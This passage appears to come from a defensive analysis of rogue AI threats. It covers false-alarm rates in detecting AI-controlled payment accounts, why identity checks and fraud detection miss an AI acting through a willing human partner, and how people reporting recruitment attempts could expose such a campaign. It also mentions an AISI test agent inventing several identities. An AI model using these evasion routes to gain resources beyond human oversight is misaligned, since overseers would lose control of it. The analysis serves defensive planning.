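Rogue accounts, like software flaws, are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a payment company has 10 million accounts and a rogue AI controls 10 of them. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one ordinary account in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Requiring flagged customers to prove their identity would clear many false alarms, and might have made it harder for AISI's agent to invent several people. It would also shut out some honest contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

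Identity checks and fraud detection don't work well against an AI with a willing human partner. An identity check confirms who opened an account but doesn't show who decides how to spend the money. Fraud detection looks for theft and deception, so it could overlook an AI that sells useful software through a real person and pays its taxes. Auditors would need to know who ultimately controls a business, which is already difficult when everyone involved is human.

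There is much less evidence for these defences than for patching or proof. Hackenburg and colleagues expect authentication and verification systems to limit whom a persuasive AI can reach, but they did not test this. The case for fraud detection against a general AI also rests mostly on reasoning about the records the AI would leave.

Recruiting people carries a risk for an AI that renting a computer does not, because people can report it. Suppose an AI approaches 5,000 people, and one in a thousand agrees to help while one in a hundred reports the approach. The AI gains 5 helpers but prompts 50 reports. Those reports might go to dozens of companies and police forces, each of which would see only one odd message. A narrow tool that matched similar reports could reveal the campaign if the organisations shared them.
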